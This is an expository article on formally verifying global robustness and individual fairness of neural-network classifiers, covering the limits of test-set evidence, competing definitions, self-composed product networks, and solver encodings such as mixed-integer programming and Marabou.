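# Formal verification of global robustness and fairness in machine learning models

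## Why a test set cannot show that a model is robust or fair

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly carried out by software, to establish that a system has a stated property in every situation it can meet. Engineers first applied it to circuits and programs, and over roughly the last decade researchers have extended it to neural networks and other models that learn from data. Much of that research concerns robustness and fairness. A model is robust if small changes to an input do not change its decision. Fairness has several meanings, but the one best suited to proof is that changing a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, does not change the decision. Either property is global when it holds throughout the feature space, the set of all inputs the model accepts, and not only for the examples that were collected.

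Developers usually judge a model by counting its mistakes on a test set, which is data they held back during training. This estimates average accuracy well, but it is weak evidence that a particular failure never happens, mostly because a test set contains only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of features and returns one of a fixed number of classes, such as "good risk" or "bad risk". Some features are continuous, such as income or the distance to another aircraft, and can take any value in a range. Others are categorical, such as sex or type of housing, and take one of a few values. Developers usually feed a categorical feature to a network as a group of zero-or-one inputs, one for each value. The feature space is the set of all inputs that combine a permitted choice of categories with a value for each continuous feature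 between its lower and upper limits.

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The usual function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

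output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the hidden neurons output 1 and 0, so the network's output is 1. Solvers depend heavily on the fact that the output is a linear function of the inputs as long as no neuron switches between zero and non-zero.

A classification network computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Many networks also turn the scores z₁, …, zₙ into numbers that add up to one, using the softmax function, which gives class i the value e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all the classes. The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence. With two classes, a margin of 0 corresponds to a confidence of 0.5 and a margin of 3 to about 0.95. The formula does not guarantee that confidence equals the probability of being right, though people often read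 it that way.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie. Two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together, so no useful classifier over continuous features can guarantee that a small change never alters a decision. The definitions that researchers verify therefore allow some small changes to alter decisions near the boundary. The same argument about testing applies to all of these definitions.

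### Tested points, proved neighbourhoods and proved spaces

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 applicants from a bank's test set, switches the recorded sex of each one and runs the credit model again. If no decision changes, the auditor knows that the model gives the same decision within each of those 1,000 pairs of inputs, but this proves nothing about any other pair. Ordinary testing only runs the model once per record and compares the result with the known answer. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that a single run can never expose a violation of global robustness, because a counterexample consists of two inputs.

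Proving local robustness supports a stronger claim than testing does. A model is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same class to x and to every input x′ within distance ε of x, where ε is the largest change that still counts as small. One such proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, and attempting it often reveals problems that accuracy figures don't show. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes results for a network that correctly classified 83.54% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. With changes of up to 2/255 allowed in every pixel value, a leading verifier could prove the correct class for 66.04% of the photographs and reached its 1,000-second time limit on 6.58%. For roughly one photograph in nine, then, the network classified the original correctly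 but gives a nearly identical image a different class.

But the proof holds only for that x. Global robustness quantifies over every x as well as every x′. Most verification research has not gone this far, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and proves local properties one test point at a time. The usual justification is that developers care about the relevant inputs and the test set represents them. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the test set is needed because there is no formal description of the relevant neighbourhoods. Boetius and Leue object that local specifications cover the input space only sparsely, while a network in use is very likely to receive inputs unlike any in the test set.

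### The arithmetic of missing a violation

Suppose a model's violations fill a thin strip along the decision boundary, covering 0.1% of the feature space. A tester draws 1,000 inputs uniformly at random and checks each for a violation. Each draw misses the strip with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The tester needs 2,995 draws to bring the chance of finding no violations below 5%. If the strip covers a millionth of the space, 1,000 draws all miss it 99.9% of the time.

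A test sample with no violations still gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Medical statisticians worked out this bound because they often study new treatments that have not yet harmed anyone. If n independent cases show no adverse event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 1,000 the bound is 0.299%, so the tester who missed the strip could still truthfully report, with 95% confidence, a violation rate below 0.3%.

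The bound never reaches zero, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. It also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. If the bank samples applicants from last year's customers, the bound no longer applies once the bank opens a branch in another region or starts lending to students. Later work provides more refined statistical guarantees for sampled fairness, but they also cover only a rate under a chosen distribution.

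Covering the whole input space with local proofs would take far too long. Suppose a model has ten continuous features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each proof covers a cube of side 0.1. Ten cubes fit along each axis, so covering the space takes 10^10 proofs, or about 317 years of computing at one proof per second. Proofs around 1,000 test points would cover at most one ten-millionth of the space. Images require far more proofs. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so even cubes of side 0.2 would require 5^784 proofs, a 548-digit number. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, make the same argument in general terms and add that robustness in one set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in the others.

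Proving robustness separately on every cube in the covering would not work even with unlimited computing time. If each cube contains only one class, then neighbouring cubes must have the same class because they share a face, so the whole box has a single class. Some of the local proofs must therefore fail for any classifier that assigns more than one class within the box, and these failures show only where the decision boundary runs. A global claim needs its own definition and method of proof.

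Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also measured how much sampling underestimates the margin a network needs before a given alteration of the image can no longer change the class. Sampling can give only a lower bound on this threshold, because each violation found shows that the threshold is higher than the margin at which the violation occurred. One experiment on handwritten digits tested whether a black 3-by-3 square in the middle of the image could change the class from "2" to "3". Their verifier, VHAGaR, found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit. Sampling, whether from a dataset or at random from all possible images, gave about a third of that value. Anyone who relied on the samples would have trusted the network at margins where violations exist. Across all the experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from dataset sampling and 25.6 times as high as those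 from random sampling.

### Who meets the untested case

If a lender's model has a violation rate of 0.3%, it will make about 600 sex-dependent decisions among 200,000 applications. The low overall rate does not help the applicants who receive those decisions. They may also be the people a test set represents worst, because few records share their combination of age, income and employment. A proof that sex never changes the decision for any input would cover these applicants even if nobody had anticipated their cases.

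Attackers are a harder problem because they do not draw inputs from any distribution. If a search can find it, a strip that random testing would miss for a century is as useful to an attacker as a large region, and attackers search using the network's own gradients. Failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, includes networks in which its designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard gradient attacks.

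Verification covers every possible input, including those that no customer or attacker would ever submit, so a model can fail because of one of them.

### Verification as a search for a counterexample

A verifier starts from a description of a violation and searches for an input to the network, or a pair of inputs, that fits it. In the competition's format, the specification is itself a description of a counterexample. If the tool shows that nothing fits the description, it has proved the property. If something does fit, the tool returns it, and anybody can check the result by running the network. Many tools can also return "inconclusive" when they neither prove the property nor find a counterexample.

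A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete one settles every case if it has enough time, though it can still exceed any deadline one sets. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Another competition entry, SobolBox, samples the network, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation and announces a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer labels these answers high-confidence but unsound. As with a test set that turns up no failures, a violation may still exist at an input that was never checked.

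Exact methods turn the network into constraints. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a logical combination of constraints, here equations and inequalities about real numbers, can be satisfied. In *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) translate a network for the SMT solver Z3. They assign a real variable to each input, neuron and output, set limits on the inputs, link the layers with equations, and add a condition describing the violation. ReLUs make the problem hard because each can be on or off. A network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 activation patterns, about 10^90, so a solver is practical only if it can discard nearly all of these patterns in large groups.

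Mixed-integer programming (MIP), a technique from operations research, addresses the same difficulty. It optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A zero-or-one variable for each ReLU represents whether the neuron is on. Because MIP optimises, it can find the size of the largest violation as well as determine whether one exists. If stopped early, it can still give a lower and an upper limit on that size.

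Over-approximation trades exactness for speed. The tool computes a set that contains every output the network can produce, and possibly others. If nothing in this set breaks the rule, the network cannot break it either. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the typical basis of verifiers that scale. The two-neuron network above shows the loss of exactness. Over the whole input box, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges puts the output between 0 and 3. The output never actually exceeds 2, because the first neuron reaches 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second is 0. A tool that adds ranges can prove that the output stays below 3.5 but not that it stays below 2.5, although both are true. If it reports 2.8 as a reachable output, that counterexample is spurious, and running the real network will show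 this.

A soundness proof covers an algorithm, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems and had one result marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Two established verifiers, NeuralSAT and nnenum, had 94 and 58 such results. The global question is also new for general-purpose tools. Until the 2026 revision, the competition's standard language for stating properties could not refer to two runs of the same network.

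### The recurring datasets

Most published results on global fairness use the same few tabular datasets about people. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted the articles that used each one: 118 for Adult, 81 for COMPAS, 35 for German Credit and 17 for Law School.

According to the *Adult* page in the University of California, Irvine, data repository, the Adult dataset holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with 14 features such as age, education and type of employer, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit holds 1,000 records, each labeled as a good or bad credit risk. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists personal status and sex, credit amount and housing among the features. Law School follows some 27,000 American law students from 1991 to 1997, and the question is whether admission-test scores and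 grades predict who passes the bar exam.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of over 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, all arrested in 2013 or 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. In the verification literature, a "COMPAS model" is normally a small network that researchers trained on such records, so a proof about it does not apply to the commercial product. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) used all four datasets, and its networks had at most 50 neurons each.

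The standard test case for robustness and safety is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, passes them through 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and produces a score for each of five advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The benchmark has ten properties, each covering a region of the input space and not just the surroundings of one test point. Four are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 problems. When the networks' original developers ran these checks, some took seconds, some took days and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

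## Definitions that a useful classifier can satisfy

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to require it at every input at once. For a tolerance ε > 0, this direct definition reads:

for all inputs x and x′: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

Here |x − x′| is the distance between the inputs, often taken as the largest difference in any single feature. If the features are continuous, only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can satisfy this condition.

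### Why the direct definition allows only constant classifiers

A classifier that satisfies the definition on a box of continuous features must give the whole box one class. The straight line between any two inputs a and b in the box stays inside it and can be divided into equal steps no longer than ε. Neighboring division points are within ε of each other, so the definition gives them the same class, and a and b must therefore share a class too. This holds however small ε is, because a smaller ε only adds steps. If a and b are a distance of 1 apart, ε = 0.001 means 1,000 steps.

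The same conclusion holds in any connected feature space, not only a box. The inputs that such steps can reach from a form a region with no boundary, because every input within ε of a reachable input is also reachable. The only such region in a connected space is the whole space, so the steps can reach every input.

Categorical features split the feature space into separate boxes, one for each combination of categories. In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues set the distance between two different categories to 1 and the tolerance for such features to 0.5, so similar inputs must have the same categories. The proof then applies within each box but not across boxes. A credit model that meets the direct definition could treat homeowners and tenants differently, but its decisions could depend only on the categories, so it could not treat two homeowners differently because of their incomes.

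Rounding the inputs does not help much, because if incomes are in whole dollars and ε is at least one dollar, the walk can still proceed one dollar at a time. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses discretised inputs and a whole-number tolerance, so it also needs a weaker definition.

The proof that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the direct definition requires alterations that can lead, step by step, from any input to any other. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen conclude that the result holds for any non-trivial alteration, which is slightly too strong. For example, a classifier that ignores the pixels under the black square in their digit experiment gives the same class with or without the square, and it need not be constant.

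### Fairness with and without a tolerance

Global individual fairness compares people in different groups. Write an input as (s, n), where s is the protected attribute and n stands for all the other features. With a tolerance, the definition reads:

for all (s, n) and (s′, n′): if s ≠ s′ and |n − n′| ≤ ε, then class(s, n) = class(s′, n′)

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, describe the tolerance as a remedy for older definitions, which compare only people who are identical in every other respect. A tiny difference in income should not prevent two applicants from being compared.

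The impossibility returns with any tolerance above zero. Suppose a bank counts applicants as similar if their incomes differ by at most $100. One woman earns $30,000 and another earns $30,100. The definition doesn't compare them with each other because they are the same sex, but it requires each to get the same decision as a man who earns $30,000. The two women must therefore get the same decision. Repeating this argument in $100 steps shows that income cannot affect any woman's decision, and the same reasoning applies to men.

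In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) trained networks with a penalty for unfairness, then checked each combination of categories for violations, allowing numerical features to differ slightly. Their network for the Adult census data passed on every combination. It was 82.34% accurate, against 84.55% for a network trained without the penalty, and predicted a high income for 17.4% of people. If the numerical features vary continuously, as solvers normally assume, the argument above implies that this network's decisions do not depend on age or working hours. The same reasoning applies to their COMPAS network, which also passed on every combination.

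Setting ε = 0 avoids the problem. Exact-match fairness compares (s, n) only with (s′, n), so a woman who earns $30,000 is compared only with men who earn exactly $30,000. No chain of comparisons connects different incomes, so the classifier can draw its boundary at any income, as long as it is the same for both sexes.

Boetius and Leue call this property dependency fairness and consider it overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the model. Khedr and Shoukry make the usual point that withholding the attribute is not enough because other features often predict it.

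With several protected attributes, the meaning of s ≠ s′ also matters. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 formula requires every protected attribute to differ, while Zhao and colleagues' formula requires at least one to differ. Suppose the protected attributes are sex and ethnicity, with two sexes and two ethnic groups, A and B. The "every" version compares men from group A only with women from group B, so a model could favour these two sets of people over everyone else and still pass. The two versions agree in the 2024 fairness proofs, which treat one attribute at a time.

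### Limiting the change in the scores

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness, and researchers have proposed more definitions since. Those that a useful classifier can satisfy differ in their criteria for which inputs count as near a decision boundary.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, limit how far the scores can move and leave the class out of the definition. Writing fᵢ(x) for the score of class i, the condition is:

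for all x and x′ and every class i: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ δ

Under this definition, inputs on either side of a boundary may get different classes, as long as no score changes abruptly. It is still in use; *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* adopted it in August 2026 for one output at a time.

The stepping argument still applies, but it now gives a limit on the total change in score. In a box with sides of length 1, with ε = 0.01, a hundred steps connect any two inputs, so no score can vary by more than 100δ over the whole box. A model whose output probability runs from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore needs a δ of at least 0.008, and a much smaller δ allows only models that barely respond to their inputs.

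A Lipschitz bound is stronger than bounded change. It requires |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ K·|x − x′| for every pair of inputs, which implies bounded change at every ε with δ = Kε. Bounded change at a single ε does not imply a Lipschitz bound, because a score can still change by δ between two nearly identical inputs.

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use bounded change as a definition of fairness. They replace the plain distance with one that measures how similar two people are for the task. The simplest version gives the protected attribute a weight of zero, so two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero. Other versions learn from data which combinations of features are related to the protected attribute and can discount those as well. This partly addresses features that stand in for the attribute, but the guarantee is then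 only as good as the learned distance.

However, a lender has to turn the model's output into a decision. If the lender approves everyone with a probability above 0.5, applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite answers, however small δ is. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object to bounded change because a change in a classifier's output matters only if it changes the class.

Bounded change still protects some decisions. If no score moves by more than δ, the winning score falls by at most δ and any other score rises by at most δ, so an input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class. A stable decision does not imply bounded change, because scores can be very steep deep inside a class, where the winning score is far above the others.

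### Confidence on one side or on both

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines a robustness property that applies only to high-confidence predictions. Its classifiers detect malicious websites and accounts, partly from features that an attacker can easily change, such as the name of a hash function in a page's code. The property requires that an input the model classifies as malicious with high confidence, for example 98%, stays classified as malicious whatever values these features take. A confidence of 98% corresponds to a score ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89, above the decision boundary, so the property holds if changing these features can never lower the score by more than 3.89.

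This resembles exact-match fairness, with the cheap features as the protected attribute. A useful classifier could satisfy it even without the threshold, which Chen and colleagues include so that cheap features can still help decide doubtful cases.

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues extended the idea to small changes in all features, where some such concession is unavoidable. Their one-sided condition is:

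for all x and x′: if x and x′ are similar and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Two inputs count as similar for robustness if every feature stays within its tolerance, and for fairness if the protected attribute differs and every other feature stays within its tolerance. Two similar inputs can receive different classes only if both have a confidence of τ or less. Raising τ weakens the requirement, so the 2024 method can find the smallest workable threshold by binary search. Zhao et al. and *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* apply the same condition to other kinds of model.

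With two classes, setting τ = 0.5, at the lower end of the scale, practically restores the direct definition, because confidence is above 0.5 everywhere except at exact ties. A proof of robustness at that setting suggests that continuous features never change the network's answer.

By 2026 Athavale and colleagues had come to regard the one-sided condition as too strict, because it failed for networks that seemed secure. They proposed a two-sided condition:

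for all x and x′: if x and x′ are similar, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. At τ = 0.8, this violates the one-sided condition but not the two-sided one. A change from a confident "dog" to a confident "cat" violates both.

The one-sided condition implies the two-sided one at the same ε and at any equal or higher τ. For robustness over a box of continuous features, the one-sided condition at ε also implies the two-sided condition at 2ε. If two confident inputs with different classes were within 2ε of each other, their midpoint would be within ε of both, so it would need to have both classes, which is impossible. The converse fails because a confident region can end abruptly at a wide region where the network predicts another class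 with low confidence.

### Margins and abstentions

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin rather than softmax. For a class c and a chosen alteration, such as a change in brightness, their condition requires every input assigned to c with a margin of at least m to keep its class under every permitted amount of that alteration. VHAGaR computes the smallest such m, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. Like the one-sided condition, this one requires confidence only at the starting input. A targeted version, for cases where some mistakes matter more than others, can allow a dog to be reclassified as a cat but not as a truck.

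With two classes, margin and confidence determine each other. With k classes, a margin of m allows any confidence between 1/(1 + (k − 1)e^(−m)) and 1/(1 + e^(−m)), depending on how many other classes score close to the runner-up. In a ten-class network, a margin of 3 can mean a confidence anywhere from 0.69 to 0.95. If all inputs with margins of at least m keep their class, all inputs with a confidence above 1/(1 + e^(−m)) do too. Translating a confidence guarantee back into margins can raise the required margin by ln(k − 1), about 2.2 for ten classes.

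*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an "abstain" class to the classifier's outputs. Its definition requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the model abstains on at least one of them. The model must therefore abstain in a band at least ε wide between any two classes. A model that always abstains meets this definition, so the property means little unless we also know how often the model answers correctly.

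The two-sided condition is the same definition applied to a network that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less. The model of Leino and colleagues instead abstains wherever a Lipschitz bound fails to certify local robustness. If every answered input is locally robust within ε/2, two inputs with different answers must be more than ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, and would again have to be assigned two classes.

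### A classifier with one input

To show that the one-sided and two-sided conditions differ, Athavale and colleagues use a classifier with a single input x that gives class 0 a score of x and class 1 a score of 0. It chooses class 0 when x is zero or more and class 1 otherwise. Its margin is |x| and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)).

With ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75, confidence exceeds τ only when |x| is greater than ln 3, or about 1.099. Two confident inputs of different classes are therefore more than 2.197 apart, which exceeds ε, so the two-sided condition holds. The one-sided condition fails because the classifier chooses class 0 at x = 1.1 with a confidence just above 0.75, but chooses class 1 at x = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, with a confidence of about 0.60.

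The one-sided condition requires confident inputs to be at least 1.5 from the boundary, while the two-sided condition requires only 0.75. The table gives the smallest setting at which this classifier meets each definition with ε = 1.5.

| Definition | Smallest workable setting | When the class may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output change | δ = 1.5 | Whenever no score moves by more than 1.5 |
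| One-sided confidence | τ ≈ 0.82 | When both inputs have a confidence of 0.82 or less |
| Two-sided confidence | τ ≈ 0.68 | When at least one input has a confidence of 0.68 or less |
| Minimal margin | m = 1.5 | When both inputs have a margin below 1.5 |
| Abstain class | Abstain when \|x\| ≤ 0.75 | Only to or from an abstention |

The general rule for bounded change would protect only predictions with margins above 2δ = 3. In this classifier, one of the two scores never changes, so a margin above δ = 1.5 is enough.

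### Whether softmax confidence deserves this role

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated and report high confidence in wrong answers. This looks like a serious problem for definitions that exempt low-confidence decisions.

I think the objection is partly mistaken.

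The definitions use confidence only to select inputs, and the verifier then checks every selected input. Poor calibration cannot make a correct proof false, because the definitions don't treat confidence as the probability of being right. If a network stays overconfident up to its decision boundary, the property fails at moderate thresholds, and the verifier can return a pair of inputs as a counterexample.

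The threshold is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the scores in the example by ten, to (10x, 0), changes no decisions but raises the smallest one-sided threshold at ε = 1.5 from 0.82 to 0.9999997. Dividing the original scores by ten lowers it to 0.54. In all three cases the guarantee covers the same inputs, those more than 1.5 from the boundary. A developer could therefore advertise robustness "above 54% confidence" without improving anything, and comparing the thresholds of two networks reveals little about which is more robust. Margins have the same defect because they also scale with the scores.

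A confidence threshold also does not restrict the property to realistic inputs, because confidence can be high on inputs unlike the training data. In the example, confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary and exceeds 0.99999999 at x = 20, even if the training data contained nothing close to 20.

Athavale and colleagues defend the exemption for low confidence by noting that rejecting predictions below a cut-off is a common way to limit risk. A person can then decide the rejected cases. The two-sided condition offers no protection if the system acts on the 60% "cat", so the operating cut-off must be at least as high as the verified τ. Calibration also matters, because an overconfident network's mistakes rarely fall below the cut-off and reach a reviewer. An attacker may also be able to overwhelm the reviewers with rejected cases, since both conditions let a small change to the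 input reduce confidence from very high to very low.

Human review is a less convincing answer for fairness. Suppose the cut-off is 80%, and a model approves a woman's loan application with 85% confidence and the same application from a man with 75%. Both confidence conditions allow this because the predicted class is the same. But the woman gets her loan at once, while the man has to wait for an official who may refuse him.

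A lender could avoid this by treating referral as a third outcome and requiring exact-match fairness across "approve", "decline" and "refer". A useful model can satisfy that requirement without a confidence exemption, because the requirement applies only to people who are identical apart from the protected attribute. Adding a tolerance for income would bring back the chain of $100 steps, so income could affect neither the decision nor the referral.

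## Joining two copies of a network and solving exactly

Global robustness and fairness are defined by comparing two runs of a network, but most verifiers check properties of a single run. Self-composition, a technique from program verification, solves this by treating two copies of the network as one larger network, called the product network. The product network maps a pair of inputs to a pair of outputs, so a property of two runs of the original network becomes a property of one run of the product network. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used self-composition to build the first automated method for verifying the one-sided confidence condition.

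### From a definition to a solver query

For robustness, a verifier builds the query in four steps:

1. It copies every variable and equation in the network. The two copies have the same weights but separate inputs, x and x′.
2. It limits both inputs to the feature space and requires them to be similar, for example |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ ε for every feature i.
3. It adds a description of the violation. For the one-sided condition, the first copy's confidence must exceed τ and the copies must choose different classes.
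4. It asks a solver for values that satisfy all of these constraints together.

If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns values that include a pair of inputs violating the property. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such pair exists anywhere in the feature space, which proves the property. For fairness, only the similarity condition in the second step changes.

The two-neuron network from the first section is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the property is that changing each input by at most 0.1 never changes the output by more than 0.25. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂, which is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The second neuron is on when x₁ is greater than x₂ and off otherwise. Since this can differ between the copies, the product network has four cases, and in each case both outputs are linear. If the second neuron is on in both copies, the outputs are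 2x₁ and 2x₁′, which differ by at most 0.2. If it is off in both, the outputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁′ + x₂′, which also differ by at most 0.2. The two mixed cases have the same limit. No case allows a difference above 0.25, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If the property allowed a change of only 0.15, the solver could return the counterexample (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), whose outputs are 1 and 1.2.

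A single copy of this network has two cases and the product network has four. In general, copying a network squares the number of activation patterns. For an ACAS Xu network, the upper limit on that number rises from 2^300 to 2^600, or about 10^180.

### Turning a ReLU into constraints

Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU exactly, using one zero-or-one variable. Let ẑ be the neuron's weighted sum and z its output, and suppose the verifier has worked out that ẑ always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a zero-or-one variable a, the constraints are:

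z ≥ 0
z ≥ ẑ
z ≤ u·a
z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ ẑ, which together with the second forces z = ẑ. When a = 0, the third constraint becomes z ≤ 0, so z must be zero. The second neuron in the example has l = −1 and u = 1.

The solver first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear problem that it can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, no violation exists. Otherwise the solver picks one of the variables, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and works on the two smaller problems. This strategy is called branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* applies it to global robustness. Tighter limits l and u make the looser problem more accurate, so verifiers often spend a lot of time computing them. If the limits show that a neuron is always on or always off, it needs no zero-or-one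 variable.

Marabou, the verifier that Athavale and colleagues used, accepts ReLU constraints directly. It uses a variant of the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear problems, to find values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then adjusts the values to repair any ReLU whose output does not match its input. It also tightens the limits on each variable, which can rule out one of a ReLU's two settings. Marabou is sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces.

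### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular network architectures and properties. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a violation exists, and the certificate can be a list of which ReLUs are on. Once these settings are fixed, only linear constraints remain, which fast algorithms can solve.

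A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. To show this for ReLU networks, it is enough to translate 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The translation gives each variable v an input between 0 and 1 and represents "not v" by 1 − v. For a clause with the three terms a, b and c, the network computes

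1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. To rule out fractions, the network also computes v − ReLU(2v − 1), which is zero only when v is exactly 0 or 1. The verifier then has to decide whether any input makes every clause equal 1 and every one of these checks equal 0. A verifier that always answers correctly can therefore solve 3-SAT.

The product network is itself a ReLU network, so deciding whether a violating pair exists is also in NP if the other conditions are linear. This is in general no easier than checking a single run, which is the special case where the second run has no conditions on it.

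The exponential growth that verification papers mention is the worst case for their own solvers. NP-completeness does not prove that verification takes exponential time. Many real networks are easier to verify, and Boetius and Leue suggest this is because trained networks use far fewer activation patterns than they could.

### Writing the property as a network

General-purpose verifiers usually accept a box of inputs and a simple condition on the output. Boetius and Leue fit global properties into this format by adding two small networks, built by hand rather than trained. The first converts a point in a box into the inputs that the property compares. Each of these inputs goes to its own copy of the network under test. The second added network receives all the inputs and outputs and computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the property holds for them. Together these form one network,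 and the verifier only has to prove that the final output is never negative.

| Property | Inputs to the copies | Number that must not be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | x and x + t, with every entry of t between −ε and ε | δ minus the largest change in any score |
| Lipschitz bound | Any x and x′ | K·\|x − x′\| minus the largest change in any score |
| Exact-match fairness | One record, repeated with each value of the protected attribute | For the best class, its smallest lead over any class in any copy |

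The small networks use only standard network operations. A maximum is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and an absolute value is max(a, −a). "Or" becomes a maximum and "and" becomes a minimum. For bounded change, the first network also clips x + t to the feature space. Checking fairness takes one copy of the network for each value of the protected attribute, so an ethnicity attribute with six groups requires six copies.

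Boetius and Leue also express monotonicity, the property that raising one feature never raises a certain output. For example, a bank might want to guarantee that more missed payments never improve an applicant's score. Their construction sorts the two values of the chosen feature but lets all the other features differ freely, which makes the property too strong. If both inputs have the same number of missed payments, either one can count as the higher, so their scores must be equal. Only a network that ignores every feature except missed payments could satisfy the property. Giving both copies the same values for the other features corrects this.

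The paper proves that the translation is exact but contains no experiments. It suggests trying α,β-CROWN, which already accepts networks with arbitrary connections. It says specialised methods will probably still be necessary, partly because a general-purpose tool has no built-in information that the copies are nearly identical.

### Approximating the confidence

The one-sided condition refers to softmax confidence, which contains exponentials that Marabou cannot handle. Athavale and colleagues replace softmax with linear pieces in two steps. They first relate it to the sigmoid function, Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(zᵢ) gives

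softmaxᵢ = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(zⱼ − zᵢ) over all j ≠ i)

Let M be the highest score among the other classes. The sum has n − 1 terms, and the largest is e^(M − zᵢ), so the sum lies between this term and n − 1 times this term. Therefore:

Sig(zᵢ − M − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmaxᵢ ≤ Sig(zᵢ − M)

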